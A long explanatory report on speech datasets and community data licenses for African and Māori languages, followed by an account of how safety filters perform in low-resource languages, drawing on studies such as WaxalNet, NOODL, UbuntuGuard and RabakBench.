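The open collections are far larger. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google-funded collection of 14,100 hours of natural speech in 19 African languages, with about 2,340 hours transcribed. Another 247 hours of studio recordings, made for building synthetic voices, bring the total to 27 languages. Universities and companies in Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya collected the data between 2021 and 2024. They kept ownership but agreed to release the data to everyone.

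To collect natural speech, the partners asked people to describe pictures on at least 50 topics, which gives livelier speech than reading aloud. Paid local experts wrote the transcripts, and a second person independently transcribed more than 30% of the clips. The two versions differed in 4.8% of characters, which is reasonable for languages with variable spelling.

The team then trained three existing recognisers on the data, separately for each language, and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. Whisper's average error rate fell from 122.5% to 51.2%, and that of Gemma 3n, a small Google model, from 98.1% to 43.4%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add words that nobody spoke.) Meta's MMS, which already covered most of the languages, improved from 51.2% to 42.3%. Whisper also improved on three outside sets of recordings, so its gains were not limited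 to the collection it was trained on. It still failed in Malagasy, where it went from producing gibberish to repeating the same short word.

Researchers outside Google soon reused the recordings. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda, cleaned the transcripts and released more than 100 speech recognisers. The table compares two versions of Omnilingual, a Meta speech model that already covers all 19 languages. The first is the largest version, with 7 billion parameters and no training on WAXAL. The second has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained further on one language at a time.

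| Language | Hours of WAXAL training data | Large version, no WAXAL training | Smaller version, trained on WAXAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acholi | 26 | 60.7% | 33.1% |
| Akan | 55 | 47.2% | 29.2% |
| Dagbani | 77 | 59.3% | 29.9% |
| Ewe | 80 | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| Dagaare | 83 | 54.8% | 28.9% |
| Amharic | 190 | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 19 languages | | 52.3% | 31.5% |

Training on 26 hours of Acholi speech nearly halved the error rate. That is less than a tenth of what Māori volunteers recorded in ten days. The gains vary widely, though. The smaller model makes about one mistake in nine words in Luganda, but it still gets 69% of words wrong in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. In Lingala, MMS did as well without WAXAL data as any model trained on it.

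Olufemi and colleagues also ran something close to a withdrawal experiment for speech. For each of seven languages, they trained Omnilingual on the other 18 and tested it on the one left out. It did 6 to 47 points worse each time than before the training, apparently because it had forgotten some of what it had learned about that language. Giving the largest version ten transcribed clips of the missing language helped, but its error rate was still 19 points higher on average than that of a model trained on the language itself.

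Recordings in related languages therefore seem to be a much weaker substitute than text in related languages is for a chatbot. The team cautions against generalizing, because Omnilingual had learned from all 19 languages before the experiment and may already have learned what it could from related ones. Even so, withholding the only recordings of a language probably harms its speakers more than withholding the same number of words of web text.

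WAXAL training also raised the same Omnilingual model's average error rate on FLEURS recordings of people reading sentences aloud, from 36.7% to 42.0%. Speakers who want both dictation and transcripts of conversation would need data of both kinds.

African Next Voices, funded by the Gates Foundation, contains over 9,000 hours of conversation. Regional grantees collected the recordings and each hosts its own part, so anyone who wants the full collection has to assemble it. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) did this in *AfriVox-v2* for a new test of speech recognisers, taking about 100 hours in 15 languages. They added 70 hours from WAXAL and 10 hours of podcasts, interviews and other public recordings. After listening to suspicious clips, they kept about 90% of the material from African Next Voices and WAXAL, which suggests the quality is good but not perfect.

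In a comparison of five speech recognisers across 14 languages, Sahara-v2, from the African health-technology company Intron Health, had an average error rate of 23.8%, compared with 32.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 32.2% for the largest Omnilingual model tested. Sahara-v2 was best in nine of the languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili. The researchers conclude that a model trained on regional data can outperform a larger one.

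The three researchers work for Intron Health, and one step in their method probably helped its model. To find bad clips, they listened to those on which their best-performing model did unusually badly. If that model was Sahara-v2, bad clips that caused errors only in Gemini or Omnilingual stayed in the test. The researchers also warn that some scores may reflect recordings that were in a model's training data. This is a general problem with open collections, since anyone can train on them, including the companies whose models are later tested on them.

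### Controlled and open collections compared

| Collection | Who controls it | Size | Reported error rate | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | A station that belongs to five tribes | About 5,000 hours, Māori and English | 8–10% in Māori | Anyone can use the transcription service; data on request |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | Under discussion with three tribes | 7 hours 45 minutes, one speaker | 6.8% (synthetic speech) | Nobody outside the project yet |
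| ViXSD | Two companies | 10 hours, eight speakers | 31.0% | Free for research and African companies |
| WAXAL | African partners, who agreed to open release | 14,100 hours in 19 languages, 2,340 transcribed | 31.5% on average | Anyone |
| African Next Voices | Regional grantees | Over 9,000 hours | 23.8% on average, in a test that mixes it with other recordings | Anyone, in separate parts |

The error rates come from different recordings in different languages, so they cannot be used to rank the projects. The table does show that community-controlled collections can be large. WAXAL is the largest collection overall, but it has only about 120 transcribed hours per language, while Te Hiku Media has trained on thousands of hours for two languages.

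Quality seems to depend more on whether speakers checked the work than on whether the data is open. WAXAL used local experts and a second reader for its transcripts, much as the station has a senior specialist review every transcript. FLEURS is also open, but its Māori part is poor because it contains errors that a fluent speaker would have caught. Control over the data lets a community insist on such checks, but an outside funder can also pay for them, as Google did.

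Open collections have a clear advantage in reuse. Within months, researchers had used WAXAL to build over 100 new recognisers and part of a new test, without needing anyone's permission. None of the controlled projects has produced anything comparable. A student in Kigali can start building a Luganda recogniser today, but would have to write to Kaitāia for permission before building one for Māori. For a language that few developers care about, that requirement could mean getting one tool instead of several.

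Te Hiku Media has built the most lasting local capacity. It has its own staff, eight powerful NVIDIA chips, a working service, and a website that about 20 Māori stations use. The evidence for the open projects is weaker because they are newer. Diack and colleagues describe building local capacity as a goal, and one of their partners, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, has since used a similar method to publish another collection of about 600 hours in six languages. The native speakers who checked WaxalNet's output worked without pay, although the most active were offered co-authorship, and this arrangement may not last.

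These differences do not show whether control helped or hurt, because the projects also differ in many other ways, most obviously in funding. New Zealand's government paid for the station's recogniser through a Māori-language fund in 2018 and a research programme from 2019, and few states with hundreds of languages could do the same for each one. Rajab and colleagues had only two companies and eight readers.

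The number of speakers matters less than their commitment. The 2,500 people who signed up in ten days equal more than 1% of the roughly 190,000 who can hold a conversation in Māori. WAXAL took three years to record about 5,000 people in 19 languages that together have over 100 million speakers. Māori has had a revival movement since the 1970s, with its own schools and radio stations, and the station's staff credit their success partly to the trust they have built. They may well be right that people contributed recordings because a tribal station, rather than a foreign company, would look after them. But nobody ran an open campaign in Māori alongside the station's, so the effect of its promise cannot be separated from that of the revival movement.

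The community projects also rely on foreign technology. Te Hiku Media trained its current model from scratch on its own data, but with NVIDIA's software and chips. ViXSD's recognisers started from Meta's MMS, and so did some of WaxalNet's. An African company could not sell those WaxalNet recognisers because Meta's license for MMS forbids commercial use, even though the open African data does not prevent it.

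Keegan also hopes to build a full language model for each tribe, such as Maniapoto. Success with speech is a poor guide to whether that would work. A speech recogniser with 120 million parameters can learn a language from a few thousand hours of audio, but transcripts of 5,000 hours would supply less than a thousandth of the text needed for training from scratch to pay off in the ATLAS experiments. A Maniapoto language model would therefore almost certainly have to be adapted from one that someone else had trained.

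## Licenses that charge outside companies or limit their use

A radio station or university that holds recordings can also set conditions when it publishes them. A community license sets terms of use for a language community's data, often with stricter terms for outside companies. Most open datasets instead carry a standard license from Creative Commons, an American non-profit, which has the same terms for every user. CC BY allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the source. Adding SA (share-alike) obliges anyone who publishes an altered version to use the same license, and adding NC forbids commercial use. CC0 gives up all rights, so users need not name the source.

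### What each license demands

Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship, came before the African community licenses and influenced them. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, writes that the license's principles are for data holders to act as guardians and for the benefits of using the data to return to the people it came from. He quotes its makers as fearing that plain open release would leave Māori "colonised digitally". In practice, a developer has to ask Te Hiku Media for permission and cannot know the answer, or the price, in advance.

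The Esethu License, which Lelapa AI devised for its isiXhosa recordings, sets more of its terms in advance. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA. Companies must request a separate license for commercial use, but Rajab and colleagues waive the fee for African ones. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but Africans hold the largest share of it. Many African startups register in the American state of Delaware to attract investors, and one whose largest shareholder is a non-African investor might have to pay.

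One of the two companies behind the dataset receives all the fees and may spend them only on producing more data, in isiXhosa or, if both companies agree, in other African languages. Speakers therefore earn money from the license only when someone pays them to make new recordings.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, takes its name from an Igbo phrase for building up a community. Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, and Melissa Omino of CIPIT wrote it with colleagues. CIPIT's *NOODL* dates its launch to a September 2024 workshop in Dakar. The license is a single document with different terms for countries the World Bank classifies as high-income and for all others, which it calls developing countries.

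Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), users in developing countries may use, alter and share the data for free if they credit its creators and publish any altered version under the same license. According to Koros and Ogonjo (2025) in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, these users may share it only within developing countries. Users elsewhere must first give the dataset's provider a benefit, such as money, access to computers, or an equal part in the project for the people who made the data. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data, but regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days.

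The table shows how the two African licenses treat different users.

| User | Esethu | NOODL |
|---|---|---|
| University in Kenya | Free for research | Free |
| Company based in Nigeria | Free, but must request a commercial license | Free, with unclear limits on where it may sell |
| Company based in China or Brazil | Pays a fee | Same terms as the Nigerian company |
| University in Germany | Free for research | Must first provide a benefit |
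| Company based in the United States | Pays a fee | Must first provide a benefit |

Sources disagree about where NOODL lets users in developing countries sell products based on the data. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, write that these users may sell them only outside developing countries, and Koros and Ogonjo describe the same limit. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If NOODL's own creators are right, a startup in Kisumu, in western Kenya, could sell a dictation app for Dholuo (also called Luo) in London but not at home, where its customers live. Speakers would not have to pay a local company for a product made from their own speech, but local companies would have little reason to make one.

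### The case for unequal terms

Okorie and Omino argue that offering everyone the same licence terms favours whoever has the most computing power. In their invented example, four African researchers spend months annotating text in 20 languages. The funder releases the work under CC0, and a global technology company soon uses it to build a translation tool that local schools and startups cannot afford. Okorie and Omino drew on conversations they had with African developers between 2019 and 2024, but they name no real product, so the example explains the concern without showing how often this happens.

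Okorie and Omino also draw on a 2022 South African case about blind readers. The Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not apply the same permission rule to everyone when it caused much greater hardship to people who cannot read print. They reason that a laboratory with thousands of chips and a startup with a few laptops also get very different value from the same permission, so a fair license should require more from the laboratory.

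Timing may matter as much as size. Tarkowski writes that well-resourced companies can take the market by releasing a product while local developers are still raising money. Omino made a similar point at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference. According to the transcript, IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), she said that a free-for-all would discourage local companies from investing because the market would "thoroughly thrash them". But some evidence suggests that an African company can compete even where large open collections exist. Intron Health's recogniser beat Google's and Meta's in nine of 14 languages, although its own staff ran the test.

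The argument for these licenses is stronger for local developers than for speakers. If a Californian company releases a good Dholuo dictation app two years before a Kenyan one does, a farmer in Kisumu can use one two years sooner. She may still end up worse off if the price is too high, the company drops the language, or the Kenyan app never gets built. That is plausible, but defenders of the licenses offer no figures on prices or abandoned products to show whether these losses outweigh the benefit of having an app sooner.

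### The objection that they enclose a commons

NOODL's creators met early resistance from advocates of open data, who thought the license would fence off something that everyone could otherwise share. Tarkowski replies that NOODL has the usual parts of an open license, including standard terms, credit and share-alike. He thinks that having to contact the provider makes the community visible to people who would otherwise treat its speech as raw material. He quotes Omino as saying that communities do want to share, but that openness in its present form "is actually harming them".

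This answers the charge that NOODL is a proprietary license, but it does not remove the deterrent. A student in Berlin has to find out what benefit the provider wants and supply it before she can start work.

The license also leaves some users unsure which terms apply to them. Koros and Ogonjo report that it defines a recipient as a person or entity that is a citizen of a developing country and resident there. It is unclear how this applies to Carnegie Mellon's campus in Rwanda, where most of the researchers behind WaxalNet work. The researchers might not have started on their recognisers if they had needed legal advice first.

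The objection has supporters in Africa too. At the forum, Elikplim Sabblah, who advises a German development programme in Ghana, praised NOODL but argued that proverbs and stories belong to everyone in a community, so the data and models made from them should be open to all. His South African colleague Deshni Govender pointed out that people within African countries also exploit local data in the name of open collaboration. A license that distinguishes only between countries does not prevent this.

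Community licenses can also make datasets harder to combine. Van Gassen notes that ordinary Creative Commons rules don't allow share-alike data and non-commercial data to be published in one dataset. This hurts small languages most, because developers have to pool whatever data exists. NOODL is incompatible with CC BY-NC-SA, the license that Esethu uses for research, so a student could not publish a collection that merged Lelapa AI's isiXhosa recordings with speech under NOODL, even though both licenses exist to help African developers. Okorie and Omino concede that another license adds to the confusion, and they call for guidance and tools that show which licenses are compatible.

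Large companies may use other data instead of a restricted dataset. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although volunteers have checked only 30 of them. WAXAL also includes Dholuo. The provider of a restricted Dholuo dataset can therefore charge only for what its recordings add. A community has far more bargaining power if it holds the only good recordings of its language.

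### Whether control produces more data

Supporters of Esethu hope that license fees will pay for more recordings. But Rajab and colleagues assume fees that would cover only about 16% of the original cost in the first year, and reaching the 893 hours they project would take nearly 550 times that amount.

Even a more generous reading doesn't produce Rajab and colleagues' figure of 893 hours. If the dataset itself grew by the 20% they assume for quarterly fees, and did so every month, the 10 hours would become 89 after a year. They also describe the growth as about fiftyfold, which would give 500 hours, but 893 is 89 times the original 10. The total fits their forecast of 700 speakers by the end of the year, since the first eight speakers recorded an average of 1.25 hours each. Perhaps they started with the number of speakers they hoped for and never checked whether the fees would pay for them.

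Rajab and colleagues report no license income. A table published in December 2025 still listed the dataset at 9 hours and eight speakers, though it may just repeat the original size.

That year, *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presented 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. It included 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 speakers, fifty times as much isiXhosa as Lelapa AI's collection. But grants from the Gates Foundation and Meta paid for it, and the data has an open license, CC BY. Way With Words, Lelapa AI's partner, also worked on it.

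After training on 50 hours of isiXhosa, a version of Whisper had a word error rate of 39.6%. The rate fell to 26.1% with 150 hours and to 24.2% with 250 hours. Each model went through its data once, so those with more data also trained for longer, which probably explains part of the improvement.

The difference between 10 hours and 504 is probably due more to funding than to licensing, because Lelapa AI had no grant of that size for its recordings. But the open collection weakens Esethu's business model, because few companies will pay for 10 hours of isiXhosa when they can get 504 for free.

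Vukosi Marivate, who led the larger project, also co-founded Lelapa AI and helped create NOODL. His team writes that it chose CC BY because it wanted openness, but that standard licenses can undermine community ownership.

A collection with commercial restrictions can still be large. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* describes NaijaVoices, a collection of over 1,800 hours of speech in Nigerian languages. It is free for researchers, but companies have to sign agreements to send support back to the communities. The article does not say who paid for the recordings or whether any company has signed.

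A better argument is that control persuades people to release data they would otherwise keep private. Volunteers translated more than 5,000 sentences between English and Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo spoken in Namibia and Angola. That is about as many as the news collection MAFAND-MT holds for a typical African language. Rajab and colleagues report that the project could not release the translations because no African-centred license existed that would benefit the people who had created them.

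For Oshiwambo speakers, the realistic alternative to a restrictive license was therefore not to release the data at all. NOODL now offers the kind of license the project lacked. If other groups are holding data back for the same reason, community licenses could increase the supply of data even if they earn no money. Nobody seems to have counted these groups.

### NOODL's first datasets

The first community to use NOODL was a group of Dholuo speakers working with Maseno University in western Kenya. Maseno University explains that people whom outsiders have long exploited may see little reason to give foreign companies their data for free, as CC0 would require. In late 2025, the group recorded speakers reading sentences aloud, with money from the Mozilla Foundation and a German development programme. *DhoNam*, the dataset's page on Mozilla's sharing platform, Mozilla Data Collective, says that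 community representatives helped choose the license after learning how the alternatives worked. The recordings came out on 20 December 2025.

Tarkowski described NOODL in April 2026 as a single license applied to a single dataset, DhoNam, but Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) had already used it in *Mafoko* for 25,089 entries from South African lists of technical terms, most of which existed only as PDFs. They kept one robotics glossary of 100 entries under its old license, which NOODL could not accommodate. Mozilla Data Collective also lists 2,154 lines of literary translation between French and Mada, a language of Cameroon, under NOODL. Adoption is a little wider than Tarkowski described, but all three datasets are small.

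The term lists have already proved useful. When the researchers added relevant entries to GPT-4o-mini's instructions, the overlap score between its English-to-Tshivenda translations and reference translations rose from 7.3 to 13.3 out of 100 for school mathematics and from 5.9 to 10.4 for election material. The scores remain very low, and each test had only 20 sentences.

The benefit that outside users owe is still undefined. NOODL leaves the provider to decide it, and Tarkowski finds too few examples of how this would work. Omino told the forum that the communities she has consulted mostly want something lasting that everyone can use, such as access to the finished tool, and that royalties do not quite meet that wish. But the provider, which sets the terms, is usually the university or company that made the recordings. NOODL's creators expect providers to consult the speakers, though Tarkowski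 notes that the license cannot enforce this.

Enforcement against users is also untested. Okorie and Omino admit that once data is public, its owners may be unable to trace misuse, let alone sue over it. They want governments to set a standard that every AI developer must follow. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so a recogniser trained on DhoNam would be hard to distinguish from one trained on the CC0 recordings. It is also unclear whether a trained model counts as an altered version of the data.

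A request form would at least show who has a copy. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes a collection in five Kenyan languages that uses such a form to track users, although its license is CC BY.

NOODL's benefit-sharing rule also does not apply to China, which the World Bank has not classed as high-income. Alibaba could train its next Qwen model on DhoNam on the same terms as a startup in Kisumu, while a small Portuguese university would have to provide a benefit. Tarkowski considers this odd, given how much of the AI industry is in China. China's income per person is close to the World Bank's threshold, but if China crossed it, users there would still have five years to comply. While NOODL was being drafted, Lelapa AI's researchers argued for a simpler line between Africa and everywhere else, which they then adopted in Esethu.

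### Funders' demands for openness

Many African projects cannot choose a community license because their funders choose the license. Okorie, whom Tarkowski cites, says funders typically require release under CC0 and argues that they should let grantees decide. She and Omino repeat this recommendation in their paper on NOODL.

Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, trace the pressure to use licenses with no restrictions partly to funders' and companies' hopes for commercial products. A non-commercial license rules out such products, and a share-alike license can discourage companies from investing because they would have to publish their improved data. Even requiring users to name sources can be awkward when recordings contain personal information.

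Institutions with more power can demand better terms. Okorie and Marivate report that researchers who asked South Africa's public broadcaster for recordings learned that they would first need a licensing deal, because models trained on the recordings might make money. Volunteers in East Africa, by contrast, recorded their voices for free for MakerereNLP, whose license allows commercial use, so they may one day have to pay for products built on their own recordings.

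At a July 2025 workshop summarised in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, Marivate said that compulsory openness can make projects less sustainable. But funders have practical reasons for requiring it. Those at the workshop worried that community terms would be hard to apply at scale and would create bureaucracy. A foundation that pays for data in 50 languages could end up with 50 sets of terms, and researchers combining the datasets would have to comply with all of them.

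Some funders are already more flexible. Govender mentioned a Google grant to Ghana NLP that came with few conditions. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) says the group decides on commercial requests case by case. Meta, one of the companies that NOODL would charge, helped to fund Okorie and Omino's work on the license.

### Open datasets with unreliable terms

Standard open licenses are simpler, but only if the label on the dataset is correct. Van Gassen audited more than 20 families of African language data and found several incorrect labels. WAXAL is presented as CC BY, but its Hugging Face page contradicts this. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* says only that the complete collection has "an open license". Van Gassen classes the problem as a misrepresented composite license, which suggests that parts of the collection carry different terms. A cautious company would have to sort this out before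 selling a recogniser trained on WAXAL, so the collection may be less open in practice than Google's announcement implies.

Other datasets have similarly contradictory terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), a collection of speech in the Kenyan language Luhya, carries a CC BY label, which allows commercial use and republication. But its page limits the data to research and forbids republication without written permission. Van Gassen also found that Tanzil, an online text of the Quran, carries a CC BY label but bans altered versions. Such a ban rules out even splitting the text into tokens or adding grammatical labels.

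Adding ethical limits can cause the same trouble. The Swivuriso team published a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning, and the AfriVoices-KE team prohibits surveillance, but their CC BY licenses permit use for any purpose. A speaker who agreed to be recorded because of such a promise may have less protection than she thinks. A community license could include these limits in its terms.

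Some data disappears because nobody maintains it. Nearly all the source links in the Congolese radio collection, for example, have stopped working. Compilers often publish links because they have no right to copy the recordings. If the stations had agreed to a license, even a restrictive one, the compilers could have kept their own copies, as the Swivuriso team does on three sites.

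## Safety filters in languages with little data

Licenses suit recordings that people made for others to use. They suit the training data for safety filters, which label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, less well. That data includes threats, insults, sexual messages and questions about suicide, often from people who never expected a developer to read them.

Bad moderation can lead to deaths. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. The paper also cites a 2023 Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

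### How developers train and score a filter

Developers usually build a safety filter by fine-tuning an existing language model on examples labelled safe or unsafe. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a filter that the American software company ServiceNow trained on about 328,000 examples, 40% of them unsafe. Language models wrote all the examples. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, used about 2.5 million text samples for the filter in *SingGuard* (2026). Low-resource languages have no training sets that large.

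Researchers then test the filter on messages that people have already labelled. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tried Llama Guard 3, Meta's open filter, on 665 prompts in the Mandarin that people use in Taiwan. Annotators had marked 133 of them as unsafe. Llama Guard caught 75 of these, missed 58 and flagged 14 harmless prompts as well. Its recall (R), the share of unsafe prompts it caught, was 56%. Its precision (P), the share of its flags that were right, was 75 out of 89, or 84%. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100:

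$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 100 \times \frac{2 \times 0.843 \times 0.564}{0.843 + 0.564} \approx 68$$

The F1 score depends heavily on how much of the test is unsafe. A useless filter that flagged every message would score 33 on the Taiwanese test, 67 on a test where half the messages were unsafe, and 87 on one where 77% were. F1 scores from different tests are therefore not directly comparable, and a filter that scores 60 can be worse than one that flags everything. Some researchers report a weighted F1, which also counts how well the filter recognises safe messages. On a test that is half unsafe, flagging everything would score only 33 by that measure.

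### How one community can suffer both errors

A safety filter can miss harmful messages, which leaves people unprotected, or block harmless ones, which silences the people who wrote them. Operators can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Many filters estimate the probability that a message is unsafe, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking it. A lower threshold blocks more threats but also more jokes. To reduce both errors, the filter has to get better at distinguishing threats from jokes, which is hard in a language it handles poorly.

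In Singlish, the local English of Singapore, someone who threatens to "jump down MRT track" (the metro track) is usually just frustrated. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that most filters treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm.

In Taiwan, Llama Guard's errors were mainly unsafe prompts that it passed. About 69% of these used a question format from local internet slang that phrases an insult as idle curiosity. When Chu and colleagues set Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, to its strict mode, most of its errors were harmless prompts that it flagged. It flagged 21 of the 532 harmless prompts, and 18 of the 21 touched on politics, including one that asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

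Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because filters judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Their example is a message asking a 13-year-old to keep a chat secret from their mother, which is sinister from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter with few examples in a language has little to go on except wording, so it flags slang that looks rude and passes a politely worded threat.

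The test covered five open systems in eleven languages, using public sets of short statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements expressed hatred without slurs or insults. Others were harmless but looked hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, an academic filter trained on 17 languages. The table shows both kinds of error, missing hateful statements and flagging harmless ones, for the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard in five of the languages.

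| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language in the table, and it also missed far more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Hindi had the lowest rate of false alarms, so a report that left out the missed hate would make Hindi speakers look the best served.

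To compare systems without depending on a threshold, the researchers measured how often each one gave a hateful statement a higher risk score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. They compared this rate with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same statements. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system did clearly worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless statements as hateful.

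A larger filter did little for Arabic and Hindi speakers, who needed it most. Averaged over nine of the languages, the score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, while native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 respectively.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Sabadin founded it, Harding is a co-founder and Kingston advises it. They tested none of its products and published their code and results so others can check the numbers. But their conclusion that existing filters judge by wording also gives Tuteliq a sales argument, since the company claims its own systems do not.

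The filters were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, and the harmless statements were chosen to be confusing, so PolyGuard is unlikely to block 60% of ordinary conversation. But none of the eleven languages is low-resource, and speakers of Ewe or Luo would probably fare worse than the Arabic speakers did.

Evidence from Africa points to the same double problem. AfriHate, a 2025 collection by Muhammad and colleagues, contains hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the regional culture. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Muhammad's team found that models' performance varied greatly between languages. The team also cited documented cases in poorer countries of platforms not moderating at all and of platforms censoring harmless posts because of a keyword.

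### UbuntuGuard's ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a test that covers more than hate speech. It draws on a Google project in which 155 experts wrote 8,091 questions on sensitive subjects that an AI system might handle badly. The experts worked in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, and included health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. One question describes a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

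The researchers used some of the English questions as seeds. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should behave in that country. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one. A filter had to identify which conversation broke the rules. The researchers translated the rules and conversations into the African languages with Google Translate.

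The team tested eight filters and seven general-purpose models in three settings: rules and conversations both in English, English rules with conversations in African languages, and both in African languages. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | All English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filters** | | | |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
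| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| **General-purpose models** | | | |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | 99 | 81 | 73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98 | 81 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98 | 83 | 81 |
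| Qwen-3.1 8B | 98 | 69 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96 | 77 | 70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94 | 80 | 65 |

About half the conversations break the rules, so a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67. When everything is in African languages, only two of the eight filters clearly beat that score. PolyGuard scores about the same in all three settings, but always below 67.

Llama Guard and NeMoGuard do badly even in English because they work from a built-in list of harms and are not designed to apply new rules. Advice that breaks a rule about Ghanaian banking may not match anything on the list. Language therefore explains Llama Guard's fall from 50 to 38 but not its low starting point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is built to read rules the operator supplies, but its smaller version still loses 19 points between English and full localization.

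General-purpose models mostly did better than the specialised filters. Fine-tuning gpt-oss as a filter raised the smaller model's localized score from 75 to 78 but cut the larger model's from 65 to 52. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns, but they did not test this explanation.

When everything was localized, the models the team examined most closely misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations, 32% of the Zulu ones, 42% of the Luganda ones and 44% of the ones in Nyanja, another name for Chichewa. The Nyanja figure is rough because that test had only 39 entries.

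The heavy use of machine translation makes the results harder to interpret. A GPT-based scorer rated each translation, and four volunteers checked 20 samples each in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo to set the pass mark. The team applied the same mark to the other languages, where no native speaker checked the translations. More than a third of the test entries failed, including all those in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, and three quarters of those in Igbo. Translations of the rules scored much worse than translations of the conversations. In Igbo, the averages were 43 for the rules and 92 for the conversations before the bad translations were dropped.

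Some of the fall from 85 to 78 for gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore come from clumsily translated rules that barely met the quality threshold. Scores would probably be lower with real users, who mix languages and use slang that Google Translate does not produce. It is unclear which effect is larger. The evidence is stronger for the drop from English to African-language conversations than for the further drop when the rules are also translated.

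### RabakBench and AfriGuard

RabakBench, a test that Chua and colleagues built in Singapore, starts with 1,341 messages in Singlish, most of them based on comments from local web forums. The rest came from a search for messages on which five existing filters made mistakes. The team checked three language models against six Singlish speakers on 50 examples, then used the models' majority vote to label every message. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then translated the messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with professional linguists supplying example translations.

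The 13 filters' scores varied widely. Amazon's commercial filter scored 67 in Singlish, 18 in Malay and under 1 in Chinese and Tamil. WildGuard, an open filter trained on English, scored 79 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard did best, each averaging 82. Both came out after the others, which suggests that developers are improving their filters.

About 77% of RabakBench's messages are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every message would score about 87, more than any filter's average. The test is therefore good at exposing unsafe messages that filters miss but poor at measuring false alarms, even though the metro-track phrase is a false alarm. It also puts some filters at a disadvantage, because the team had searched five of them, including Amazon's and Llama Guard 3, for mistakes.

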